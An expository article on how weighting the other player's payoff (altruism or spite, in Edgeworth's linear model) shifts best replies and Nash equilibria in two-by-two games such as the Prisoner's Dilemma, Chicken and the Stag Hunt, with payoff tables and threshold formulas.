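# How Altruism and Spite Change the Nash Equilibria of Two-Player, Two-Action Games

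## What is a two-by-two game, and how is concern for the other player put into it?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its smallest model is the two-by-two game, in which two players each choose between two actions, giving four possible outcomes. Economists, biologists and political scientists use these games to think about price wars, arms races, shared pastures and animals competing for food.

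The usual analysis assumes that each player tries only to maximize their own payoff. But many people will give something up to help another person, which is altruism, or to harm another person, which is spite. The simplest model of both adds the other player's payoff, multiplied by some number, to the player's own payoff. The number is positive for altruism and negative for spite. This change can turn one game into another with different equilibria, and altruism does not always raise the players' original payoffs.

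### Payoff tables and best replies

A payoff table lists what each player receives in each outcome. In the table below, called Game A, each player either cooperates or defects. Player 1 picks the row and player 2 picks the column, each without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff, and the second is player 2's.

| Game A | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
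|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These numbers are *material payoffs*: money, points or (in biology) offspring, before any concern for the other player enters.

A *best reply* is an action that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the other. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so defecting is the best reply. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so defecting is again the best reply. An action that is the best reply to everything the other player might do is a *dominant action*.

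A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices, each a best reply to the other, so neither player can gain by switching alone. It is *pure* when both players pick a single action with certainty. An equilibrium need not be good for either player. Game A has exactly one pure equilibrium, mutual defection, which gives each player a payoff of 1. Mutual cooperation would give each player 3, but it is not an equilibrium because either player could get 5 by switching.

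### Mixed equilibria

Some games have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. Player 1 takes both coins if they match, and player 2 takes both if they differ.

| Matching pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In every cell, one player wants to switch. If both play heads, player 2 would switch to tails. Player 1 would then switch to tails, player 2 would go back to heads, and player 1 would follow, which returns them to both playing heads.

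The game does have an equilibrium if players can randomise. If player 2 shows heads with probability q, heads earns player 1 an average of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, and tails earns 1 − 2q. If q were 0.6, player 1 would show heads every time and win 0.2 per round on average, so player 2 would do better by switching to tails. The two actions earn player 1 the same average only when q = 1/2. The same calculation for player 2's actions gives player 1 a probability of 1/2 too, and this pair of probabilities is called a *mixed equilibrium*.

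Player 1's payoffs determined player 2's probability. In any mixed equilibrium of these games, each player's probabilities leave the other player indifferent between their two actions. This is odd, and it has strange consequences once players care about each other.

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. The survey *Evolutionary games on graphs* cautions that the theorem proves only that an equilibrium exists and doesn't predict which one players will reach when there are several.

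### The Prisoner's Dilemma and its neighbours

Game A is *symmetric*, meaning that it stays the same if the players swap roles, so four payoffs describe the whole table. By convention, T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, and S (sucker) for cooperating with a defector. In Game A, (T, R, P, S) = (5, 3, 1, 0).

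Any game with T > R > P > S is a *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Some writers, including Hashidate (2026) in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, also require 2R > T + S, so that two players do better by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other. Game A meets this condition, since 6 > 5, and so does a second Prisoner's Dilemma, Game B, with (T, R, P, S) = (5, 4, 2, 0). Two selfish players would defect in both games, but players who care about each other may play them differently, which is why the report uses both.

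Swapping two of Game A's numbers can produce either of two other famous games. Swapping P and S gives *Chicken*, with the order T > R > S > P, so mutual defection becomes the worst result. The game is named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Swerving is cooperating, and each driver wants to hold straight only if the other swerves. Swapping T and R instead gives the *Stag Hunt*, with the order R > T > P > S. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone, so hunting stag (cooperating) is best if the partner does the same but catches nothing otherwise.

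| Game | Payoff order | Example (T, R, P, S) | Pure equilibria | Chance of cooperating in the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5, 3, 1, 0 | both defect | no mixed equilibrium |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 5, 3, 0, 1 | one cooperates, the other defects (two ways) | 1/3 |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | 3, 5, 1, 0 | both cooperate; both defect | 1/3 |

The last column uses the same calculation as the pennies example. In the Chicken example, if the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating gives an expected payoff of 3p + (1 − p) and defecting gives 5p. The two are equal at p = 1/3.

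The four letters fit *Battle of the Sexes* less neatly. In this game, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a Bach concert and the other a Stravinsky concert.

| Battle of the Sexes | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Meeting at either concert is a pure equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, each person goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. They then meet with probability 4/9, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3, less than the 1 that each would get by always meeting at the other's favourite.

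### Four patterns of best replies

There are many named two-by-two games, but they fall into only a few kinds when classified by their equilibria. Each player compares their two actions twice, once against the other player's first action and once against the second. If there are no ties, each of these four comparisons has two possible results, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible arrangements. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) sorts all sixteen by the number and type of their equilibria.

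| Pattern | Best replies | Arrangements | Equilibria | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant action | at least one player has an action that is best whatever the other does | 12 | one, pure | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Coordination | both players want to match | 1 | two pure, one mixed | Stag Hunt, Battle of the Sexes |
| Anti-coordination | both players want to differ | 1 | two pure, one mixed | Chicken |
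| Cycle | one player wants to match, the other to differ | 2 | one, mixed | matching pennies |

A dominant action for just one player is enough to determine the outcome of a game, because the other player can predict that action and choose the best reply to it.

Whether a game is one of coordination or anti-coordination depends partly on how its actions are named. Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine (2017), in *Empathy in Bimatrix Games*, point out that relabelling player 2's actions turns either kind into the other. In Battle of the Sexes, for example, the players want to choose the same action if the actions are called Bach and Stravinsky, but different actions if they are called "insist on my favourite" and "give way". The distinction does matter in games where "cooperate" and "defect" have a fixed meaning, because it separates agreeing to cooperate from one player exploiting the other.

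Powers and colleagues also write that in coordination games both pure equilibria are better for both players than the mixed one, which is true of Battle of the Sexes but not of all coordination games. In the Stag Hunt example above, the mixed equilibrium gives each hunter an average payoff of 5/3, which is less than each gets when both hunt stag but more than the 1 each gets from mutual defection.

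In a symmetric game, the signs of two differences identify the pattern. T − R is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, and P − S is what a player gains by defecting on a defector. Hashidate links T − R with greed and P − S with fear. According to *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025), defection is dominant if both differences are positive, the game is an anti-coordination game if only T − R is positive, and it is a coordination game if only P − S is positive. If both are negative, cooperation is dominant and there is no dilemma. A cycle cannot occur in a symmetric game, because it needs one player who wants to match the other's action and another who wants to differ.

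The proviso about ties matters because ties add many cases. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) names 15 classes, and in most of them some player is indifferent between two actions. Ties are rare when payoffs are arbitrary numbers, but when a weight rises smoothly from zero, a tie occurs at the exact value where a best reply switches.

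Players may not reach these equilibria. Pangallo and colleagues studied players who learn from past rounds and adjust quickly. In games with a dominant action, and in coordination games, play settled at or near a pure equilibrium. In games with a cycle, play often kept circling or became chaotic, and never reached the mixed equilibrium. It is therefore safer to treat a mixed equilibrium as a point of balance than as a prediction of how players will behave.

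Finally, the pattern of best replies doesn't determine how well the players do. Suppose each player in Game A gets 3 extra units whenever the other defects. The payoffs become (T, R, P, S) = (5, 3, 4, 3). T − R is still 2 and P − S is still 1, so selfish players reply as before and both defect. But mutual defection now gives each player 4 and mutual cooperation gives each 3, so the game is no longer a dilemma. Selfish players can ignore the extra units because their own actions don't affect whether they receive them, but a player who cares about the other must take them into account because each player's action decides whether the other gets them.

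### The linear model

Write a for player 1's material payoff in some outcome and b for player 2's. In the linear model of social preferences (the economists' general name for preferences that depend on what others receive or intend), player 1 chooses so as to maximise

a + λ₁b

and player 2 chooses so as to maximise

b + λ₂a.

The *weight* λ (lambda) is how much a player values one unit of the other's material payoff relative to one unit of their own. At λ = 0 the player is selfish. At λ = 1 the player counts both payoffs equally and so maximises their sum, and at λ = −1 the player maximises their own payoff minus the other's, a − b. Unless stated otherwise, weights lie between −1 and 1. This assumes that the two players' payoffs can be measured on the same scale, which is easier to accept for money than for happiness.

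Putting these expressions into every cell of a symmetric game gives the *transformed game*. In Hashidate's general form, with λ for the weight, it looks like this:

| Transformed game | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | (1 + λ₁)R, (1 + λ₂)R | S + λ₁T, T + λ₂S |
| **Player 1 defects** | T + λ₁S, S + λ₂T | (1 + λ₁)P, (1 + λ₂)P |

Suppose both players in Game A give the other's payoff a weight of 1/2. A player who cooperates with a defector receives 0 while the defector receives 5, so the cooperator's adjusted payoff is 0 + ½ × 5 = 2.5. The same calculation gives the payoffs in the other cells.

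| Game A with λ = 1/2 | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.5, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Defecting is still the best reply to a cooperator (5 versus 4.5), but the best reply to a defector is now to cooperate (2.5 versus 1.5). Neither action is dominant any more, and the payoffs are ordered as in Chicken. In each pure equilibrium, one player cooperates and the other defects.

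When one player defects and the other cooperates, the transformed table lists 5 for the defector and 2.5 for the cooperator. The defector receives 5, but the cooperator receives nothing, and the 2.5 comes entirely from concern for the defector's payoff. The Nash equilibria of the transformed game show what the players will do, but their gains and losses should be measured in material payoffs.

Material and transformed payoffs are easy to confuse. When both players have the same weight λ, the transformed payoffs in any cell add up to 1 + λ times the material total. With λ = 1/2, the total for mutual cooperation in Game A therefore rises from 6 to 9, although neither player's material payoff changes. The same confusion can arise over a result in Powers and colleagues, that altruism can reduce inequality between the players and spite can worsen it. Their proof shows that, at a given outcome,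 the difference between the *transformed* payoffs is 1 − λ times the material difference, which itself does not change. In Game A, raising the weight from 0 to 1/2 replaces an equilibrium in which both players get a material payoff of 1 with pure equilibria in which one gets 5 and the other gets 0.

CORE Econ's *Social preferences*, a unit of a free online economics course, makes the same distinction between a player's monetary pay-off and their utility, the number that ranks outcomes by how much the player wants them. In its example, two farmers, Anil and Bala, each choose between a toxic pesticide and a gentler method of pest control, with pay-offs (T, R, P, S) = (4, 3, 2, 1). If Anil is selfish, the pesticide is his dominant action. If he is altruistic enough, the gentler method becomes dominant, even though every income in the table stays the same.

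CORE Econ does not use the linear model, and another of its examples shows what that model rules out. Zoë, a student, has won £200 and may share it with a flatmate. At the point where each of them has £120, Zoë would give up £4 for the flatmate to get £10 more, which amounts to a weight of 0.4. Under the linear model, that weight would hold at every division of the money. Each pound given away would lower Zoë's utility by 1 and raise it by only 0.4, so Zoë would keep all the money. In the textbook, Zoë gives away £60 because concern for the flatmate grows as the flatmate's share shrinks, which a fixed weight cannot express. This limitation matters less in a game with only four outcomes, and the linear model lets us find every best reply with simple arithmetic.

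### Edgeworth's coefficient and the other notations

The model is older than game theory. The Irish economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth described it in a footnote to *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). Two parties, X and Y, are bargaining over a contract, and their own utilities are P and Π. Edgeworth suggests that if they feel some sympathy with each other's interests, X may aim to maximise P + λΠ, where λ, the same letter as above, is "a coefficient of effective sympathy", and Y may aim to maximise Π + μP.

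Edgeworth used it for a different purpose, in a footnote on the contract curve, the set of bargains that the parties cannot change to the benefit of both. As the coefficients rise, the curve shrinks towards the single bargain with the greatest total utility. An appendix to *Mathematical Psychics* describes a person between pure egoism and pure utilitarianism, for whom a neighbour's happiness "counts for a fraction" that shrinks with social distance. According to *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (Baccini, 2025), Edgeworth hoped that physiologists would find the cause of sympathy in the brain, and held that some classes, races and sexes had a greater capacity for pleasure and should count for more in the total. Later economists used his tools without adopting these views.

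Another common way to express the same preference is a weighted average, (1 − α)a + αb. *Altruistic Duality in Evolutionary Game Theory* uses such an average, with a weight that runs from 0 for a fully egoistic player to 1 for a fully altruistic one. Powers and colleagues credit the average to Edgeworth's appendix, but Edgeworth gives the agent's own pleasure full weight and multiplies only other people's by a fraction, which is the linear form again. Powers and colleagues weight each payoff separately and allow a player's weight on their own payoff to be negative.

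Dividing the average by 1 − α gives a + [α/(1 − α)]b, so λ = α/(1 − α). This leaves the equilibria unchanged, because multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number changes none of that player's comparisons. The conversion matters because an α of 1/2 means equal concern for self and other, while a λ of 1/2 means half as much concern for the other as for oneself.

Psychologists who study *social value orientation*, a person's general leaning in dividing things between self and other, prefer to express concern for the other player as an angle. They plot the player's own payoff, a, on the horizontal axis and the other's payoff, b, on the vertical axis. A person's preference is then a direction θ on that plane, and the person maximises a cos θ + b sin θ. Dividing by cos θ gives a + b tan θ, so λ = tan θ.

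| Weight λ | Average form α | Angle θ | The player maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | no equivalent | −45° | own payoff minus the other's |
| −1/2 | −1 | about −27° | own payoff minus half the other's |
| 0 | 0 | 0° | own payoff |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | about 27° | own payoff plus half the other's |
| 1 | 1/2 | 45° | the sum of both |

People with angles between 45° and 90° value the other player's payoff more than their own. At 90°, a player gives no weight to their own payoff, and no finite λ corresponds to this angle.

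## How does a weight on the other player's payoff change a player's best replies?

The linear model changes every number in a payoff table, but a player's best replies depend only on comparisons between pairs of those numbers. These comparisons are easy to follow in a game from *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) because its two players differ. Two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1. If they choose the same place, they split its customers equally.

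| Hot-dog vendors | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor 1 at the airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **Vendor 1 at the beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

The beach is a dominant action for both vendors, so two selfish vendors meet there and earn 300 and 100 dollars.

Now suppose that vendor 2 cares about vendor 1, who is at the beach. If vendor 2 moved from the beach to the airport, vendor 2 would earn $20 less (80 instead of 100) and vendor 1 would earn $300 more (600 instead of 300). With a weight of λ₂ on vendor 1's payoff, the move is worth −20 + 300λ₂ to vendor 2, so vendor 2 moves if λ₂ is greater than 1/15.

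### Threshold weights

The same calculation works in every two-by-two game. Hold the other player's action fixed. Choosing the first action instead of the second changes the player's own material payoff by some amount, the *own effect*, and changes the other player's material payoff by some amount, the *effect on the other*. In the transformed game,

gain from choosing the first action = own effect + λ × effect on the other.

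If we plot this gain against λ, we get a straight line. Unless the line is flat, it crosses zero exactly once, so the best reply to a given action switches at most once as λ rises. The switch comes at the *threshold weight*

λ* = −(own effect) / (effect on the other).

If the choice has no effect on the other player, the line is flat and no weight changes the best reply.

A threshold measures how much of their own payoff a player gives up for each unit the other player gains. Vendor 2's threshold of 1/15 means that vendor 2 gives up a fifteenth of a dollar for each dollar vendor 1 gains. The threshold is positive when the action that is better for one player is worse for the other, so altruism can cause a switch. It is negative when the same action is better for both, and then only spite can cause a switch. A threshold falls between −1 and 1 only if the choice affects the other player more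 than the player making it.

A player whose weight rises past a threshold always switches to the action that gives the other player more, because the slope of the line is the effect on the other player's payoff. Extra altruism therefore never lowers the other player's material payoff if the other player's action stays fixed, but it may do so once the other player responds.

Each player has one threshold for each of the other player's actions, and so at most two. The vendors have these four between them:

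| Airport instead of beach, for | Own effect | Effect on the other | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1, when vendor 2 is at the airport | −480 | −40 | −12 |
| Vendor 1, when vendor 2 is at the beach | −60 | +100 | 3/5 |
| Vendor 2, when vendor 1 is at the airport | −160 | −120 | −4/3 |
| Vendor 2, when vendor 1 is at the beach | −20 | +300 | 1/15 |

The first row describes extreme spite, because vendor 1 would have to give up $480 to cost vendor 2 just $40 by following it to the airport.

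In a symmetric game, the formula gives a threshold of (T − R)/(R − S) against a cooperator and (P − S)/(T − P) against a defector. Hashidate uses the same two ratios for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Game A, the thresholds are 2/3 and 1/4.

If the other player randomises, the two effects are averaged over that player's actions. Suppose player 2 in Game A cooperates with probability q. Cooperating then lowers player 1's average payoff by 1 + q and raises player 2's by 4 − q, so the threshold is (1 + q)/(4 − q), which rises from 1/4 to 2/3 as q goes from 0 to 1. Biologists ask a similar question about how closely related two animals must be for natural selection to favour altruism between them. *On the suitability of the 2 x 2 games* uses the payoffs of Game A as its example and finds that the relatedness needed varies with how often the others cooperate.

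### Nine rectangles

Two thresholds divide a player's possible weights into three bands. Both players' thresholds together divide the plane of λ₁ and λ₂ into at most nine rectangles. Best replies don't change within a rectangle, so the pure equilibria don't either. Any mixed equilibrium also persists, though its probabilities may change. The next table gives the pure equilibria of the vendors' game for weights of any size.

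| | λ₂ below −4/3 | λ₂ from −4/3 to 1/15 | λ₂ above 1/15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **λ₁ above 3/5** | none | vendor 1 at the airport, vendor 2 at the beach | one at each place (two ways) |
| **λ₁ from −12 to 3/5** | both at the beach | both at the beach | vendor 1 at the beach, vendor 2 at the airport |
| **λ₁ below −12** | both at the beach; both at the airport | both at the beach | none |

So one set of material payoffs can produce all four patterns of best replies. Two very spiteful vendors play a coordination game, since each wants to follow the other. Two altruists play an anti-coordination game. When one vendor is very spiteful and the other is altruistic, the spiteful vendor wants to follow the altruist, who wants to avoid the spiteful vendor, so their best replies form a cycle, as in matching pennies. In the other five rectangles, at least one vendor has a dominant action.

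Weights between −1 and 1 fall only in the four rectangles at the top right. Within that range, altruism changes the vendors' equilibria but spite does not.

At extreme weights, a player's own payoff hardly matters, so a very spiteful player picks whatever hurts the other most and a very altruistic one picks whatever helps most. If the player's choice affects the other's payoff whichever action the other takes, the best replies at one extreme are therefore the reverse of those at the other. Each threshold reverses one of the two replies. A vendor's best reply depends on the rival's location at both extremes, so reversing one reply gives the vendor a dominant action in the middle band. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is dominant at the spiteful extreme and cooperation at the altruistic one, so in the middle band the best reply depends on the other player's action. If the two thresholds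 are equal, there is no middle band.

Powers and colleagues drew a map of this kind for the Prisoner's Dilemma. They sorted each player's weight into negative, low, medium and high, which makes sixteen cells. Negative and low weights lead to the same equilibria, so only nine regions differ in their best replies. When both weights are medium, the map lists mutual cooperation, mutual defection and a mixed equilibrium. These are the equilibria of Game B, but not of every Prisoner's Dilemma. In Game A with both weights at 1/2, one player cooperates and the other defects, as the earlier table showed.

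A change in one player's weight can also change what the other player does. Fasoulakis, Bakopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *On Altruism and Spite in Bimatrix Games*, give this example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players are selfish, Right is dominant for player 2, so player 1 plays Bottom and each gets 1. Fasoulakis and colleagues then give player 2 a weight of 1 and leave player 1 selfish. Left becomes dominant for player 2, so player 1 switches to Top. Player 1 then gets 4 and player 2 gets 2. Any weight above 1/2 has the same result, because player 2 prefers Left against Top once the weight exceeds 1/4, and against Bottom once it exceeds 1/2. Between 1/4 and 1/2, both (Bottom, Right) and (Top, Left) are equilibria.

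### On a boundary

A player whose weight is exactly at a threshold is indifferent between two actions, which can create infinitely many equilibria. Suppose λ₁ = 3/5 and vendor 2 is selfish, so vendor 2 always chooses the beach. Vendor 1's transformed payoff is 240 + 3/5 × 200 = 360 at the airport and 300 + 3/5 × 100 = 360 at the beach. Every mixture of the two is a best reply, so the equilibria form a continuous line from both vendors at the beach to vendor 1 at the airport and vendor 2 at the beach. The ends of the line are the pure equilibria of the neighbouring rectangles. Vendor 1 values all these equilibria equally, but the material payoffs to vendors 1 and 2 range from 300 and 100 at one end to 240 and 200 at the other.

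A tie between a player's replies to an action affects the equilibria only if the other player uses that action. At λ₁ = −12, vendor 1 is indifferent between the beach and the airport when vendor 2 is at the airport. But a selfish vendor 2 never goes to the airport, so the only equilibrium is still for both vendors to be at the beach. This is why neighbouring rectangles in the table sometimes have the same entry.

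In the most extreme case, both players are indifferent between their actions whatever the other does, and every pair of strategies is an equilibrium. Powers and colleagues point out that none of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable, meaning none can resist a small group of players who behave differently.

A weight of zero can also be a threshold. If a player earns the same from either action, but the other player gets 10 from one and nothing from the other, a selfish player may choose either action or any mixture of them. Even a slightly altruistic player will choose the action that gives the other player 10, and even a slightly spiteful player will choose the one that gives nothing.

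Some game theorists use this sensitivity to choose among the equilibria of ordinary selfish games. De Marco and Morgan (2007), in *Slightly Altruistic Equilibria in Normal Form Games*, add a small positive multiple of the others' payoffs to each player's own payoff, then shrink the multiple to zero. They keep only the equilibria that are limits of equilibria of these altered games. Every finite game has at least one such equilibrium when players can randomise. Karagözoğlu, Keskin and Sağlam (2013), in *A minimally altruistic refinement of Nash equilibrium*, use the other player's payoff only to break ties in a player's own payoff. In the example above, both methods select the action that gives the other player 10.

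### Games in which moderate weights change nothing

In a zero-sum game such as matching pennies, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so b = −a. Player 1 then maximises

a + λ₁(−a) = (1 − λ₁)a.

In a zero-sum game, any weight below 1 only multiplies player 1's payoffs by a positive number. The same is true of player 2, so the pure and mixed equilibria don't change. A player loses one unit for every unit the other player gains, and a player who values the other's unit at 0.99 will keep it. Dividing a fixed sum of money works the same way, because the fixed sum only adds a constant to the payoffs.

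In games at the other extreme, both players always receive the same payoff, so b = a. Helping or hurting the other player then has the same effect on player 1's own payoff, so player 1 maximises (1 + λ₁)a, and player 1's best replies don't change as long as the weight λ₁ is above −1.

Every threshold in a zero-sum game is 1, so spite of any size leaves the players' best replies unchanged. In a game of identical payoffs every threshold is −1, so altruism of any size leaves them unchanged. If both players' weights are exactly at the threshold, all the transformed payoffs are zero and every pair of strategies is an equilibrium. These thresholds assume that the two players' payoffs are on the same scale. If player 2 gained three units for every one that player 1 lost, player 1 would start trying to lose once their weight passed 1/3.

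Powers and colleagues prove that "empathy" can turn matching pennies into a coordination game, which only seems to contradict this. In the example they use, player 2 puts a negative weight on their own payoff and so wants to lose the coins. In the linear model, player 2 wants to lose only when λ₂ is greater than 1.

### Shared interest and conflict

Most games lie between these extremes, and simple algebra separates the two elements. Let s = (a + b)/2 be the average of the two players' payoffs in a cell, and let d = (a − b)/2 be half the difference. Then a = s + d and b = s − d. Kalai and Kalai use this to write any two-player game, in exactly one way, as the sum of a team game, in which both players receive s, and a zero-sum game, in which player 1 receives d and player 2 receives −d.

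| Vendor 1, vendor 2 | Material payoffs | Shared interest | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, airport | 120, 40 | 80, 80 | 40, −40 |
| Airport, beach | 240, 200 | 220, 220 | 20, −20 |
| Beach, airport | 600, 80 | 340, 340 | 260, −260 |
| Beach, beach | 300, 100 | 200, 200 | 100, −100 |

They themselves study bargaining between selfish players who can sign contracts and pay each other. They propose that the vendors start from the best result of the team game, 340 each, then add 100 to vendor 1's share and subtract 100 from vendor 2's, because vendor 1 wins the zero-sum game by 100 when both play it well. Vendor 1 ends up with 440 and vendor 2 with 240.

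The same split makes it easy to see what a weight does when both players have the same one. Player 1 maximises

(s + d) + λ(s − d) = (1 + λ)s + (1 − λ)d,

and player 2 maximises (1 + λ)s − (1 − λ)d. Fasoulakis and colleagues write the transformed game in this form. Raising λ turns up the shared interest and turns down the conflict. The two count equally at λ = 0. At λ = 1/2 the shared interest counts three times as much as the conflict, and at λ = −1/2 it counts a third as much. At λ = 1 the conflict disappears and both players maximise the same number, the total payoff. At λ = −1 only the conflict is left, and the game is zero-sum.

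Two players who both want the highest total may still not reach it. If vendor 1 is at the airport and vendor 2 is at the beach, they earn 440 in total. They would earn 680 if they swapped places, but if only one of them moved, the total would fall to 400 or 160. Their current locations are therefore an equilibrium at λ = 1.

When the weights differ, the split no longer has a single dial, but Fasoulakis and colleagues show that each player's preference is still a blend of two simple aims. An altruist's is

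(1 − λ)a + λ(a + b),

a weighted average of their own payoff and the total. A spiteful player's is a similar average of their own payoff and their lead over the other, a − b.

Fasoulakis and colleagues also prove that, in games with many actions, finding an equilibrium is easy when both weights are 1 or both are −1, but in general as hard as for selfish players ("PPAD-complete" in complexity theory) when both lie strictly between −1 and 1.

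Their proof shows that, for any fixed weights strictly between −1 and 1, every game, including small ones, is the transformed version of some other game, apart from a change of scale. For example, suppose two players have weights of 1/2 and material payoffs (T, R, P, S) = (5, 1.5, 0.5, −2.5). Their transformed payoffs are (3.75, 2.25, 0.75, 0), exactly three quarters of those in Game A, so these two partial altruists will defect, just as selfish players do in Game A.

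### The same game to selfish players, a different game to altruists

Suppose that vendor 1 also owns a café at the airport, which loses 400 dollars whenever vendor 2 sets up a cart there. Vendor 1's payoffs in the left-hand column fall from 120 and 600 to −280 and 200. The gap between them is still 480, so vendor 1's incentives are the same as before. Vendor 2's material payoffs have not changed, so two selfish vendors still meet at the beach.

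When vendor 1 is at the beach, vendor 2's move to the airport used to raise vendor 1's earnings by 300 dollars, but now it lowers them by 100. The move is now worth −20 − 100λ₂ to vendor 2, so vendor 2 goes to the airport only if λ₂ is below −1/5. Mild altruism used to be enough, with λ₂ above 1/15. Now vendor 2 goes only out of spite, to hurt vendor 1.

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) shows that, when players are selfish, adding to one player's payoff an amount that depends only on what the others do changes neither that player's incentives nor the game's equilibria. The paper calls this part of a game *nonstrategic*, and notes that it still affects how good the equilibria are for the players. Analysts can remove it before looking for equilibria if the players are selfish, but not if they are altruistic or spiteful. For example, in Game A a weight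 of 1/4 makes cooperation as good a reply to a defector as defection. In the earlier variant, where each player gets 3 extra units whenever the other defects, this takes a weight of 1, and cooperation is not the best reply to a cooperator at any weight.

This also limits the results about zero-sum games and games with identical payoffs. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2016) calls two games *strategically equivalent* if each player's gain or loss from switching actions is the same in both. In each of the following three games, either player can give up 1 unit of payoff, but the effect on the other player differs between games.

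| Effect of paying 1 unit | Type of game | Threshold for paying |
|---|---|---|
| The other player gains 3 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 1/3 |
| The other player gains 1 | zero-sum | 1 |
| The other player loses 1 | identical payoffs | −1 |

All three games are strategically equivalent, since paying always lowers a player's own payoff by 1, and no selfish player pays in any of them. But a weight of 1/2 makes both players pay in the first game and does not change what they do in the other two. The results therefore hold only if a game is itself zero-sum or has identical payoffs, and being strategically equivalent to such a game is not enough.

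The selfish analysis leaves out half of the information in a two-by-two table. The table contains eight numbers, and *Representation Theory of the Symmetric Group in Voting Theory and Game Theory* (2015) describes a way to divide them into four quantities that determine the Nash equilibria, two constants that affect no decision, and two quantities that govern "other behavioral features".

Altruists and spiteful players respond to the last two in addition to the usual incentives. There is only one for each player because vendor 1's own incentives already fix the difference between vendor 2's effect on vendor 1 when vendor 1 is at the airport and when it is not. The café could therefore only shift both effects by the same amount. In the original game, when vendor 2 moves to the airport, vendor 1 loses 120 dollars if it is there and gains 300 if it is not, a difference of 420. With the café,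 vendor 1 loses 520 or 100, which is the same difference.

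## Which pure equilibria appear and disappear in the best-known games?

In a symmetric game whose players have the same weight, the two thresholds given earlier determine every pure equilibrium. Cooperation is the best reply to a cooperator when

λ > (T − R)/(R − S),

and the best reply to a defector when

λ > (P − S)/(T − P).

These formulas assume that R > S and T > P, which means cooperating always helps the other player. This is true of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and most versions of the Stag Hunt. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium if λ is above the threshold against a cooperator, and mutual defection is one if λ is below the threshold against a defector. An equilibrium in which one player cooperates and the other defects requires λ to be above the threshold against a defector but below the threshold against a cooperator.

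### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In every Prisoner's Dilemma both thresholds are positive, because defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Selfish players therefore defect, and spiteful players have even more reason to. A selfish player in Game A gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator. To a player with a weight of −1/2, the same choice is worth 3.5, because it also lowers the other player's payoff by 3.

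Altruists do cooperate once their weight is high enough, but Games A and B differ in when helping is cheap.

| Cooperating instead of defecting | Own loss | Other's gain | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A, against a cooperator | 2 | 3 | 2/3 |
| Game A, against a defector | 1 | 4 | 1/4 |
| Game B, against a cooperator | 1 | 4 | 1/4 |
| Game B, against a defector | 2 | 3 | 2/3 |

In Game A, a player gives up less by cooperating with a defector than with a cooperator. When the weight λ is between 1/4 and 2/3, a player does best to cooperate with a defector and defect on a cooperator, so the pure equilibria are those of Chicken, with one cooperator and one defector. In Game B, a player gives up less by cooperating with a cooperator. In the same range of λ, a player does best to match the other's action, so the pure equilibria are those of the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection.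 At λ = 1/2, for example, Game B's payoffs (T, R, P, S) change from (5, 4, 2, 0) to (5, 6, 3, 2.5), which are ordered as in a Stag Hunt. In either game, both players defect when λ is below 1/4 and cooperate when it is above 2/3.

The altruism threshold against a cooperator is higher than the one against a defector exactly when greed, T − R, exceeds fear, P − S, or equivalently when T + S > R + P. Economists then call the players' actions *strategic substitutes*, because cooperating becomes less attractive as the other player becomes likelier to cooperate. When T + S < R + P, cooperating becomes more attractive as the other player becomes likelier to cooperate, and the actions are *strategic complements*. The actions are substitutes in Game A, where T + S is 5 and R + P is 4, and complements in Game B, where the sums are 5 and 6.

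If both players put the same weight λ on each other's payoff, and λ is above −1, strategic substitutes cannot become complements. The transformation multiplies the difference between T + S and R + P by 1 + λ, which is positive, so the difference keeps its sign. Altruism can therefore turn Game A into Chicken but never into a Stag Hunt.

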